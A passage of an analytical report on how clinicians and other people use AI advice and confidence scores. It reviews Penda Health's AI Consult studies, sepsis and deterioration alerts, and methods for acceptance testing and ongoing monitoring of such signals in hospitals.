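Many staff misread the band. They identified the days that required action almost perfectly with or without it, scoring about 0.95 on a measure that combines missed days with wrongly chosen ones, where 1 is perfect. They scored only between 0.28 and 0.50 when asked which days had the most or least uncertain forecasts. Some had therefore become less confident because of a display they did not understand, although lower confidence would be appropriate if they had previously overestimated the forecasts.

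Planners' confidence also had no clear relationship with their accuracy. The researchers made the uncertainty bands by hand for the exercise, and nobody had to accept or reject a forecast, so the experiment cannot show whether the bands would lead to better staffing. It does show that a hospital should test whether staff can read an uncertainty display before treating their reaction to it as good judgement.

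### People without special training

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that a confidence score affected when people followed an AI system but did not improve their accuracy. The 72 participants in the main experiment predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. They followed the system more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. The researchers suggest that accuracy did not improve because people found the same cases hard as the system did, so their own judgement was also unreliable when the system's confidence was low.

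Like the vehicle experiment, this shows that people can use a score sensibly without benefiting from it. Participants in the experiment by Du and colleagues also adjusted their behaviour to the figures they saw, but they did benefit, mainly because they made fewer unnecessary checks.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how people used right and wrong advice. In one experiment, 80 people in four groups answered ten logic questions from a law school entrance test with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the model got right and four that it got wrong. The table shows three of the groups.

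| Shown with the model's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The probabilities made people better at correcting wrong answers but worse at using right ones, by about the same amount, so they seem to have simply made people disagree more often. With 20 people in each group, even that difference could be due to chance. The first two groups would both have done better by accepting every answer, which would have given them 60%. The explanations helped with both right and wrong answers, possibly because people could follow the argument and notice where it failed.

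Explanations did not have this advantage in an experiment with visual puzzles. Eighty people in four groups again had help from a system that was right 60% of the time, and another 20 worked without it. People who saw the system's explanation corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The group that saw probabilities also had the highest accuracy, at 60.5%, but the differences between the kinds of support were not statistically significant.

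The probabilities in the puzzle experiment contained information that people failed to use. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the software had kept its own answer whenever its first choice was clearly more probable than its second, and used the participant's answer otherwise. The gain would have come mainly from cases where the first choice was clearly more probable and correct, but people had rejected it. The researchers devised this rule after the experiment and did not test it on new participants, but the result suggests that a score can be good enough to improve decisions even when showing it to people does not improve theirs. In such cases, using the score to decide when the software should ask the operator may work better than displaying it.

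An older, simpler experiment supports the same point. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then gave a 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that the image contained a target, and these percentages matched how often targets were present. Some trials had no aid, and participants learned after every trial whether they had been right.

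When the stated confidence rose from 25% to 75%, participants reported more targets, whether or not a target was present. Their averages for the clearer images imply that they found 59% of the targets at 25% confidence and 81% at 75%. In images without a target, their rate of false reports rose from 26% to 63%. They were right to report targets more often at 75%, because a target was more likely. But the same averages imply that they were right about 70% of the time at both levels, and they would have been right 75% of the time if they had ignored the image, reported a target at 75% and reported none at 25%.

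The aid's reputation also affected participants' responses. Half the participants believed they had an advanced system and half believed theirs was obsolete, although the advice was equally good. When the images were poor and the aid's confidence was 75%, the first group reported a target in an average of 20.3 of 24 trials and the second in 17.8. A product's name or marketing could therefore change how a user responds to the same confidence score.

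### Confident accusations

People sometimes resist an AI's confident judgments, particularly accusations. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as a car accident were true or contained lies. A fictitious AI system rated each account from −50 (certainly deceptive) to +50 (certainly truthful), and participants answered on the same scale. The system was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other.

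Participants moved the score an average of 19 points towards truthful when the system judged an account deceptive, but only 5 points towards deceptive when it judged an account truthful. They also moved further from accusations as the system's confidence increased. This is partly due to the scale, because someone who ignored the system and always answered 0 would be 45 points away from a score of −45 but only 5 from a score of −5. Moving away from an extreme score is therefore not the same as rejecting the verdict, despite what the paper's title suggests.

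The size of people's corrections to "truthful" verdicts did not change significantly with confidence. People treated accusations differently, and the scale cannot be the reason, because it had equal room on both sides and both kinds of verdict had the same range of scores. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest, hesitate to accuse them, and overestimate their own ability to spot lies.

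This reluctance reduced people's accuracy when the system was good. On its own, the accurate system separated true from deceptive accounts with an AUC of 0.90, but people who saw its verdicts achieved only 0.76. With the poor system, people's AUC was 0.57 and the system's was 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone saw a score, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better or worse with only the verdict. The reluctance may not apply to a sepsis alert, which doesn't involve accusing anyone, but it could matter for software that flags possible child abuse or a colleague's mistake.

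### When a score helps

A confidence score can improve a decision only if it changes which judgement the operator should follow. The vehicle aid is right 90% of the time at high confidence and 60% at low confidence, so if each level occurs equally often, it is right 75% of the time overall. An operator whose own judgement is right 70% of the time should therefore always accept the advice if she sees no score. If she sees the score, she should accept high-confidence advice and use her own judgement for the rest. She will then be right 80% of the time, the average of 90% and 70%.

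If an operator's own judgement is right only 55% of the time, she should accept the aid's advice even when its confidence is low, so the score does not help her. The same is true if she is right 85% of the time when the aid's confidence is high and 55% when it is low. Her average is still 70%, but she is weak in the cases where the aid's confidence is low. Deciding whether an aid should withhold an answer depends on the same comparison between her accuracy and the aid's, but here the operator has to make it herself for each case.

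This explains how a person can be nearly as good as the machine and still gain nothing from its score. To benefit, the person needs information that the machine lacks, particularly in cases where its confidence is low. The nurse in the emergency department can see that the man is grey and breathing fast, which may not be in his chart. A participant guessing a stranger's income usually has nothing comparable to add. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy proposed this explanation for their own result, and it fits several of the other results, but it remains conjecture for professionals. A hospital could test it by giving all clinicians the same chart and score but letting only some of them see the patient.

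There is more direct evidence that a score has to separate right advice from wrong to be useful. When Fregosi and colleagues reversed the confidence labels on the same system's answers, most of the benefit disappeared. Poelitz and colleagues found that people caught more errors when researchers placed hedges on the wrong answers. Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, compared people who had only a weather radar image with people who also saw the probability that a flight route would pass close to dangerous weather. The probability improved their decisions, and the improvement grew with the accuracy of the aid. Parmar tested a risk score, not a confidence score, but the requirement is similar. It is less certain that separation explains the difference between the pilots and the students, because those two experiments also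 differed in their participants, tasks and displays.

Experts are probably better than non-experts at catching wrong advice because they know more, but they may also reject more correct advice because they trust their own judgement. Direct comparisons, including the one by Dratsch and colleagues, support the first effect, although researchers cannot assign expertise at random. It is harder to predict which group benefits more overall. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which AI advice improved experts' and non-experts' performance by similar amounts, six in which non-experts gained more and two in which experts did. Very little of this evidence concerns stated confidence. Training clinicians about AI may not make up for a lack of expertise in the task, since Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with such training still followed wrong advice.

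Time pressure could make a score more valuable, because an operator who cannot check everything has to choose what to check. The paper on the vehicle experiment suggests this may be why graded alarms helped in some earlier studies, where people had a second task. Time pressure could also make a misleading score more dangerous, because people would have less time to notice that a confident answer is wrong. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a time limit made doctors' unaided diagnoses worse, but doctors with AI support relied on it and did as well as those without the limit. This is direct evidence that time pressure makes good advice more valuable, but not that a confidence score adds anything. To test that, researchers would have to show the same scores to people with and without a time limit, and count their responses to right and wrong advice separately.

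How much feedback matters is also largely conjecture. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can feel the aircraft get worse within seconds and try something else, and pilots who saw updated confidence did so more often. A radiologist may wait months to learn that she missed a cancer, or never find out. Feedback isn't enough to make a confidence score useful, because the students who chose vehicles received it after all 200 missions and still gained nothing measurable from the score, but it might be necessary for learning what a score means in practice. None of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed gave clinicians feedback on their performance, so its effect on how clinicians use AI advice is unknown.

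## What alerts and error flags have done in hospitals and clinics

An alert helps a patient only if staff respond to it, the response changes the patient's care, and the change improves the outcome. Staff may answer every alert without helping patients, for example if a nurse replies "will notify the doctor" each time but the doctor has already started antibiotics. Studies of alerts in live use therefore have to measure all three steps and rule out other reasons why patients did better.

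### How AI Consult works

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients are treated by clinical officers, who train for three years and are not physicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' work as they record it.

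Whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, and the officer can choose whether to open the message. Red opens a pop-up that she must view and acknowledge before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

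Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. Officers had to request advice from an earlier version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version at first showed nothing when the model found no problems, so officers waited in case a warning was still coming. The green tick solved this. Red alerts about gaps in the patient's history appeared too often, so Penda made the model's instructions more lenient. It kept red for missing vital signs, although a message about a missing input is closer to an error report than an alert. Red can therefore mean a missing temperature or a dangerous prescription, and an officer has to read the message to find out which.

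### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software checked the notes but hid the results, so Korom and colleagues could compare the alerts one group saw with those the other group would have seen, over nearly 40,000 visits.

| Share of visits | Alerts shown, start | Alerts shown, end | Alerts hidden |
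|---|---|---|---|
| First check red in any category | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Last check still red in any category | 35–40% | 20% | about 40% throughout |

At first, officers who saw the alerts left about as many visits in red as officers who did not, partly because responses were slow and red alerts did not always appear. Penda made the software faster and in March began to coach the officers. Colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers told each officer how often she left a visit in red and how she ranked. The share of visits left in red then fell by about half, although it rose again towards the end among the officers who left the most visits in red.

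The first check came back red less often over time, which suggests that officers had learned to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them. They may also have learned what a note needs to include to avoid a red result.

108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. From March on, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and that just under 50% had a treatment error, compared with about 57%. In February, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. The officers also had more practice and faster software by March, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

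The physicians judged care from the officers' notes, so an officer who explained the follow-up to a patient but did not write it down would seem to have forgotten it. A fuller note can also make the same care look better, and by the end, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The physicians also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on whether a treatment contained an error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because they did not know which group they were rating, their disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, but it makes the error rates themselves uncertain.

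The final colour was a reasonable guide to the quality of treatment. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. With errors in about a third of green visits, an officer who takes the green tick as approval of her treatment is relying on it too much. The colour did not indicate whether she had chosen the right diagnostic tests, as the error rate for those was about 30% for every colour.

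The study did not show that patients did better. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could be due to chance, and only 39% of patients answered. Patients may also be poor judges of their treatment. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted medicines.

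The tool also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without it.

Staff safety reports included one death in each group. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after the software had produced several red alerts that staff could not see. In the group with the tool, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the model had recommended rechecking the infant's breathing and giving oxygen. This happened early on, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but they could review only cases that someone had noticed and reported. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

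### The randomised trial

A smaller but more rigorous test of whether patients did better began four days after the rollout study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the analysis.

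The tool still used GPT-4o. The paper gives the version as the "May 2025 release", which cannot be right because patients were enrolled in April 2025. This may be a mistake for May 2024, when OpenAI first released the model. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the results apply to one version of one model and that newer ones may do better.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Physicians judged each case without knowing which officers had the tool. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

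After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result probably reversed because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585.

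An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the tool cuts failures from 4% to 3% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.75% at another. If 60% of patients with the tool attend the first clinic, but only 30% of those without it do, the overall failure rate is 2.1% with the tool and 1.9% without it. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is compatible with no effect, since the trial's estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

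Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, but a fall that large was probably never realistic. Even if treatment errors caused every failure, 13% fewer errors would reduce the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Most of the patients had infections, many of which clear up whatever the officer prescribes. Planned the same way, a trial able to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5% would need roughly 40,000 patients.

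The trial was also too small to rule out rare harm from the tool. Only six patients died and 27 went to hospital. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but detecting modest differences in how often they occur would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or referral on arrival, and a red alert might matter most for those patients.

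An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But particular decisions showed no clear improvement. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, and officers were no better at diagnosing or treating high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, but the pattern suggests that the notes improved more than the care. The extra consultation time had mostly disappeared, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

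The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed all of the advice in 20% of cases, part of it in 57% and none of it in 23%. The panel thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases (72%). Officers must have followed at least part of the advice in more than 480 of these, even if every outright refusal was unjustified. Those cases would have counted as successes in a record of whether staff "responded", although in most of them the officer had probably left out something that mattered.

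### Sepsis alerts

By contrast, Boussina and colleagues found fewer deaths than expected with COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, but their study design was weaker than a randomised trial. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the alert was introduced with 1,152 from the five months after.

Nurses replied to about 94% of alerts, and in more than half of those replies they said they would notify the doctor at once. Patients received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments in 53.4% of cases, compared with a forecast of 48.4% without the alert. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses had said they would notify the doctor, but nurses would be most likely to do that for patients who looked infected, and doctors might have treated those patients sooner anyway.

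In the five months with the alert, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, down 0.8 percentage points from 10.3% before it. The often-quoted relative fall of 17% instead compares 9.5% with 11.4%, the rate that a statistical model forecast for the same months without the alert. More than half of that 1.9-point difference comes from the forecast that deaths would have risen. Some rise was plausible, because the alert ran from December to April and patients with sepsis do worse in winter. But both departments introduced the alert at the same time, so there was no hospital without it to check the forecast against. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

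The alert could also have changed who counted as having sepsis. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. If the alert led doctors to test and treat more patients with mild infections, more of them would have met the definition, and the death rate would have fallen without anyone's survival improving. The number of patients with sepsis did rise, from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but winter infections may explain the increase. Patients were also about equally ill at the onset of sepsis in both periods, which counts against the idea that the alert added milder cases. Boussina and colleagues did not study the effect on patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they did not need.

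Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, another sepsis alert, at five sites. Among patients with sepsis, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Boussina and colleagues call the data compelling, although the study was not randomised.

All the patients in that comparison had an alert, so the result concerns a prompt response to an alert, not the alert itself. Clinicians also decide which alerts to confirm first. A man with a fever and an obvious chest infection is easy to recognise and may respond well to standard treatment. A woman with cancer and vague symptoms may wait longer for a diagnosis and be more likely to die in any case. Such differences would make a quick response look more useful than it is. If clinicians instead went first to the patients who looked sickest, a quick response would look less useful than it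 is. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but a clinician's impression of the patient may not be recorded. Short staffing is another possible explanation, because it would delay other care as well as the response to alerts.

### Alerts to rapid response teams

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends its alerts directly to rapid response teams, small groups of staff who go to patients on ordinary wards when their condition worsens. The alerts are based on the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that Epic's software calculates every 15 minutes from data such as vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. When the score reaches about 60, the team gets a message on its phones. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the software withholds the message if the patient is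 already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

Nahass and colleagues evaluated this system in 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the share of high-risk stays with a team activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.82.

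The unadjusted percentages give an odds ratio of 0.76, so measured differences, such as how ill the patients were, probably account for some of the fall. Unmeasured differences may account for more. An odds ratio of 0.82 corresponds to about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk stays, and 122 more stays per 1,000 had a team activation. If the additional activations explained the whole benefit, they would have prevented more than one death for every four activations, which is a lot to expect. The alerts may also have brought the team sooner to patients it would have seen anyway.

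Other changes at the same hospitals could also have reduced deaths. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group was still introducing Epic's record system and was due to finish in October 2024. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* mentions a new sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths. The researchers credit staff training, greater awareness and alerts together. Pennic writes that the study "proved" the benefit of the messages to the team, but comparing periods before and after several changes cannot isolate the effect of one of them.

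A randomised trial avoids this problem because both groups go through the same changes over time. NEJM Journal Watch describes one that covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. Its warning system analysed nurses' records rather than relying on vital signs and laboratory results. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This is stronger evidence that a warning system can save lives than any of the before-and-after comparisons. But the trial randomised units, not patients, so chance differences between the units could have affected the result. The death rate was also about 40% lower with the system, which is a large effect for a warning system.

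### Who receives the alert and what they have to do

| Alert | Recipient | Requested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, red | The clinical officer treating the patient | View the message, then change the decision or leave it |
| COMPOSER | The nurse who opens the chart | Reply that she suspects no infection, that treatment is in progress or that she will notify the doctor |
| TREWS | A clinician | Confirm the alert |
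| RWJBarnabas, red | The rapid response team | Go to the patient and assess him |

An officer who gets a red alert from AI Consult can act on it immediately, but the alert is about her own decision. In early tests, Penda found that officers were uncomfortable taking back a plan they had already explained to the patient, so it moved the checks to earlier points in the visit.

San Diego sent its alerts to nurses because they open charts often. An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and not open the right chart in time. The nurse can examine the patient and judge whether the alert is plausible, but a doctor still has to order the treatment. At RWJBarnabas, the team did not make the original decision and does not need to have the chart open.

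San Diego's nurses also received far fewer alerts, with each nurse getting an average of 1.65 from COMPOSER a month. A typical officer at Penda had about 35 visits a week in the rollout study, and at least a third of them produced a red alert, or about a dozen a week. This may be one reason Penda needed coaching to get officers to respond, while San Diego's nurses replied to nearly every alert from the start.

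Another hospital used the same Epic score as RWJBarnabas but asked ward nurses and doctors to respond together. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike except that only one triggers the alert, so the design largely rules out trends over time as an explanation. The study included 9,938 patients and found that the alert reduced the risk of a team activation, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points, though this result applies only to patients near the threshold.

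A team activation therefore counted as a bad outcome at this hospital, whereas at RWJBarnabas it was the response the alert was meant to produce. Both choices make sense, because this hospital wanted ward staff to treat patients before they needed the team and RWJBarnabas wanted the team to come sooner. But staff already treating a patient may call the team less often even if the patient is just as ill. A change in the number of activations, in either direction, does not show that patients did better.

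## Testing a signal with its operators and monitoring it in service

The Penda trial enrolled nearly 10,000 patients without establishing whether the tool helped them, and no hospital can run a trial of that size each time it changes a message on a screen. But a hospital can find out within weeks whether its own nurses make better decisions with the signal than without it. It does this with an acceptance test, an experiment it runs before the signal goes live, with a pass mark that it has set in advance.

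### The test, step by step

The hospital first recruits people who will use the signal. For a sepsis score, these are emergency nurses from day and night shifts, including new and temporary staff. Nurses who helped design the display should not take part, because they already know what it means. Published experiments are a poor substitute for testing with these users. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Twenty of them used lay people or online crowd workers, and about seven only simulated the AI system.

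Each nurse works through three sessions of 60 cases: one with the patient's chart alone, one with the chart and the software's advice, and one with the chart, the advice and its confidence score. Comparing the chart-only session with the session that adds advice shows the effect of the advice, and comparing the two sessions with advice shows what the score adds. The organisers vary the order of the sessions and rotate the cases among them, so that no one type of session always has the easiest patients or the most tired nurses. At two minutes a case, a session lasts two hours.

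In each set of 60, the advice is right in 48 cases and wrong in 6. The other 6 contain a wrong input, such as a weight in pounds or another patient's blood result. The wrong advice should be real mistakes the software made on past patients, shown with the scores it gave at the time. If the organisers invented mistakes and gave them low scores, the score would look far better than it is. Hedges looked better than they were for the same reason when Poelitz and colleagues placed them on wrong answers. The mistakes should include both false alerts and missed cases, because nurses respond to them differently.

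The software should flag only half of the wrong inputs. Nurses have to catch some faults without help, and a flag on one value may lead them to assume the others are correct. If the organisers vary which faults the software flags, they can compare how often nurses notice the same fault with and without a flag.

The test also has to reproduce the time pressure of a shift, because otherwise it measures what nurses can do when they are unhurried and uninterrupted. Someone can observe a few shifts beforehand and record how long nurses spend on an alert and how often other work interrupts them. The test then uses the same time limits and interruptions, with a second task such as preparing medicines.

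The organisers report each of these results separately for each session:

- the share of correct decisions when the advice was right
- the share of correct decisions when the advice was wrong, with false alerts and missed cases apart
- the share of wrong inputs that nurses noticed before acting on them
- the time from the signal to the correct action, for typical and for slow responses
- workload, from a standard questionnaire and from performance on the second task

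The clock should stop at the correct action, because a click that closes a message takes a second and helps nobody.

### How precise the results are

With 20 nurses, each session type has 20 × 6 = 120 trials with wrong advice. If nurses reject the advice in about half of them, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 120) = 0.089

or about 9 percentage points either way. The 960 trials with right advice give a much firmer figure, with a margin of about 2 points if nurses decide correctly in 90% of them.

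The calculation treats the 120 trials as independent, but six come from each nurse, and a nurse who accepts one wrong suggestion is more likely to accept another. To allow for this, the organisers multiply the margin by √(1 + (k − 1) × r), where k is the number of these trials per nurse and r is the correlation between two trials by the same nurse. The margin grows to 11 points if r is 0.1 and to 13 points if r is 0.2.

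Reusing the same cases also widens the margin of error. If all 20 nurses read the same six wrong suggestions, the result depends heavily on those six patients. If the correlation is 0.1 both between readings of the same case and between readings by the same nurse, the margin exceeds 16 points. Using 60 different mistakes, with two nurses reading each one in each session type, brings it back to about 11. Collecting more of the software's past mistakes is usually cheaper than recruiting more nurses.

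These margins limit the pass mark the hospital can set. Even if the trials were independent, a test with 120 wrong suggestions per session type would probably detect a rise in correct rejections from 50% to 68%, but could easily miss a rise to 60%. Detecting the smaller rise four times out of five would take about 385 trials per session type, or 64 nurses. Using the same nurses in every session makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but correlations between trials make it less precise. A small hospital can share a test with others that use the same software, or accept that it can rule out only large effects.

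### How many mistakes to plant

If the software is wrong in 2% of cases in normal use, twenty nurses who each review 60 ordinary cases would see wrong advice about once each, or 24 times in total, and the margin of error would be 20 percentage points. Planting mistakes in 30% of cases, the rate in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, would reduce the margin to 5 points. But nurses who saw mistakes that often would soon check everything, so the test would measure how they perform when they are warier than they are on the ward.

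A 10% rate of planted mistakes is a compromise, and nurses may still notice it. The organisers can begin each session with 15 or 20 right suggestions, spread the mistakes unevenly and not say how many there are. They should also look separately at the first mistake each nurse meets, since that is closest to normal use. If nurses reject 30% of the first wrong suggestions and 60% of the last, the average overstates how careful they will be in normal use. With 20 nurses, though, the result for first mistakes has a margin of error of 22 percentage points. The organisers could get the same 120 trials at a more realistic rate by planting two mistakes per session instead of six, but they would need 60 nurses instead of 20.

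Planting mistakes also disturbs the score's calibration. Suppose 1% of outputs scored 99% are wrong in normal use. If the test raises the overall share of wrong advice from 2% to 10%, the odds of a mistake at every score are multiplied by about 5.4, so about 5% of the outputs scored 99% are wrong in the test. The organisers should tell nurses afterwards that the test contained extra mistakes. Otherwise, the nurses may distrust a score that is accurate on the ward.

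### Why average accuracy, agreement and trust mislead

Accuracy was the most common measure in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, reported by 16 of the 22. But average accuracy depends on how many mistakes the organisers planted in the AI's advice. In a hypothetical test, showing nurses the confidence score lowers their accuracy from 95% to 92% when the advice is right and raises it from 30% to 50% when the advice is wrong.

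| Share of advice that is wrong | Average accuracy without the score | Average accuracy with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75.5% | 79.4% |
| 10% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| 2% | 93.7% | 91.2% |

The nurses behave the same way in every row. A hospital that tested the score with 30% wrong advice would conclude that it helps, but average accuracy falls when nurses use it on a ward where only 2% of advice is wrong. With separate rates for accepting wrong suggestions and rejecting right ones, the hospital can calculate the effect at its own error rate. In 1,000 cases on that ward, nurses with the score would accept 4 fewer wrong suggestions and reject about 29 more right ones. The score is worth using if accepting a wrong suggestion does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

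Agreement rates are even less informative, because they don't distinguish between accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice. If the software gives wrong advice in 6 of 60 cases and a nurse agrees with it in 54, she may have accepted all the right advice and rejected all the wrong advice, or she may have accepted all 6 wrong suggestions and rejected 6 right ones. The share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice has the same weakness, because it counts changes for the better and for the worse together.

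Raees and Papangelis also stress that ratings of trust need not match what people do. A good error report may even lower these ratings. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, says in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase a user's trust. A hospital that chose the display with the highest trust rating might therefore choose the one that reported the fewest faults.

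Ten of the 22 studies use a more precise approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Participants answer first, see the advice and then give a final answer. The researchers calculate two rates from the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

relative AI reliance = changes from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

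relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

These rates separate good judgement from coincidence. A nurse who was going to reject a suggestion anyway gets no credit for following advice, and one who would have made the same mistake alone does not count as misled. However, this leaves a smaller sample. If nurses' first answers are right in half of the 120 cases with wrong advice, relative self-reliance is based on only 60 trials and has a margin of error of 13 points.

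The two rates also leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, although a signal can change the decision in these cases too. A nurse may correctly suspect sepsis, see the software agree with a confidence of only 55%, and change her mind. Or she and the software may both wrongly consider a patient low-risk, until an error report about his temperature makes her measure it again and find a fever. An acceptance test should count both outcomes.

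Asking for an answer before showing the advice can also change the result. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved reliance. On the ward, an alert often reaches the nurse before she has formed an opinion, so a test that makes her answer first may overstate how well she will resist wrong advice. It is safer to show the advice when she would normally see it, and to use the session without software to estimate what nurses would have decided alone. Asking for an answer first is realistic for a radiologist who always reads the scan before opening the software's result.

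The review lists the display of an AI system's uncertainty among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance. It cites only one study for this, so the review adds little to the evidence from experiments on confidence scores.

### Training on the signal

Nurses in the test should receive the same training that all staff will receive later. If the organisers coach 20 volunteers for an hour and the hospital then trains everyone else by email, the results will not apply to the rest of the staff.

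The training should cover what event and time span the score refers to, how often an alert is correct at this hospital, how often the event occurs when there is no alert, and what to do after each error report. It should also include practice, with feedback, on cases where high-scoring advice was wrong and cases where low-scoring advice was right. Otherwise, nurses may learn to accept all high-scoring advice and reject the rest, which works only if low-scoring advice is usually wrong.

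EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn about a system beforehand and draw on to interpret it when there is no time for an explanation. If an update changes what a score of 30 means, staff who rely on what they learned about the old version will misread the score and feel fairly sure they are right, so the hospital has to retrain them before it switches.

### Monitoring in service

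A test before launch cannot show how nurses will use the score after a year, or whether it will still be accurate, so the hospital has to keep measuring both, separately for each site.

| Measure, each month | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Calibration at each level of confidence | Different patients, new laboratory methods or a software update |
| Alerts per nurse and shift | More sick patients if it rises; missing data if it falls |
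| Overrides: share of advice that staff reject | Worse advice, tired staff or better judgement |
| Input flags: share of values that fail a check, by type | A faulty device or new form if it rises; a check that has stopped running if it falls to zero |

Measured calibration varies by chance from month to month. If a site has 300 outputs a month with scores of about 80%, the share that is right will normally be within 4.5 points of 80%. With 12 sites, the hospital group makes 144 such comparisons a year, and about seven will fall outside this range by chance. The group could sensibly withdraw the score when the gap reaches 7 points, which would happen by chance only once every two or three years across all sites. A second trigger, a gap of more than 4.5 points in the same direction for two months running, would catch smaller, lasting changes. A site with only 30 such outputs a month has to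 combine several months of data, because its normal monthly range is 14 points either way.

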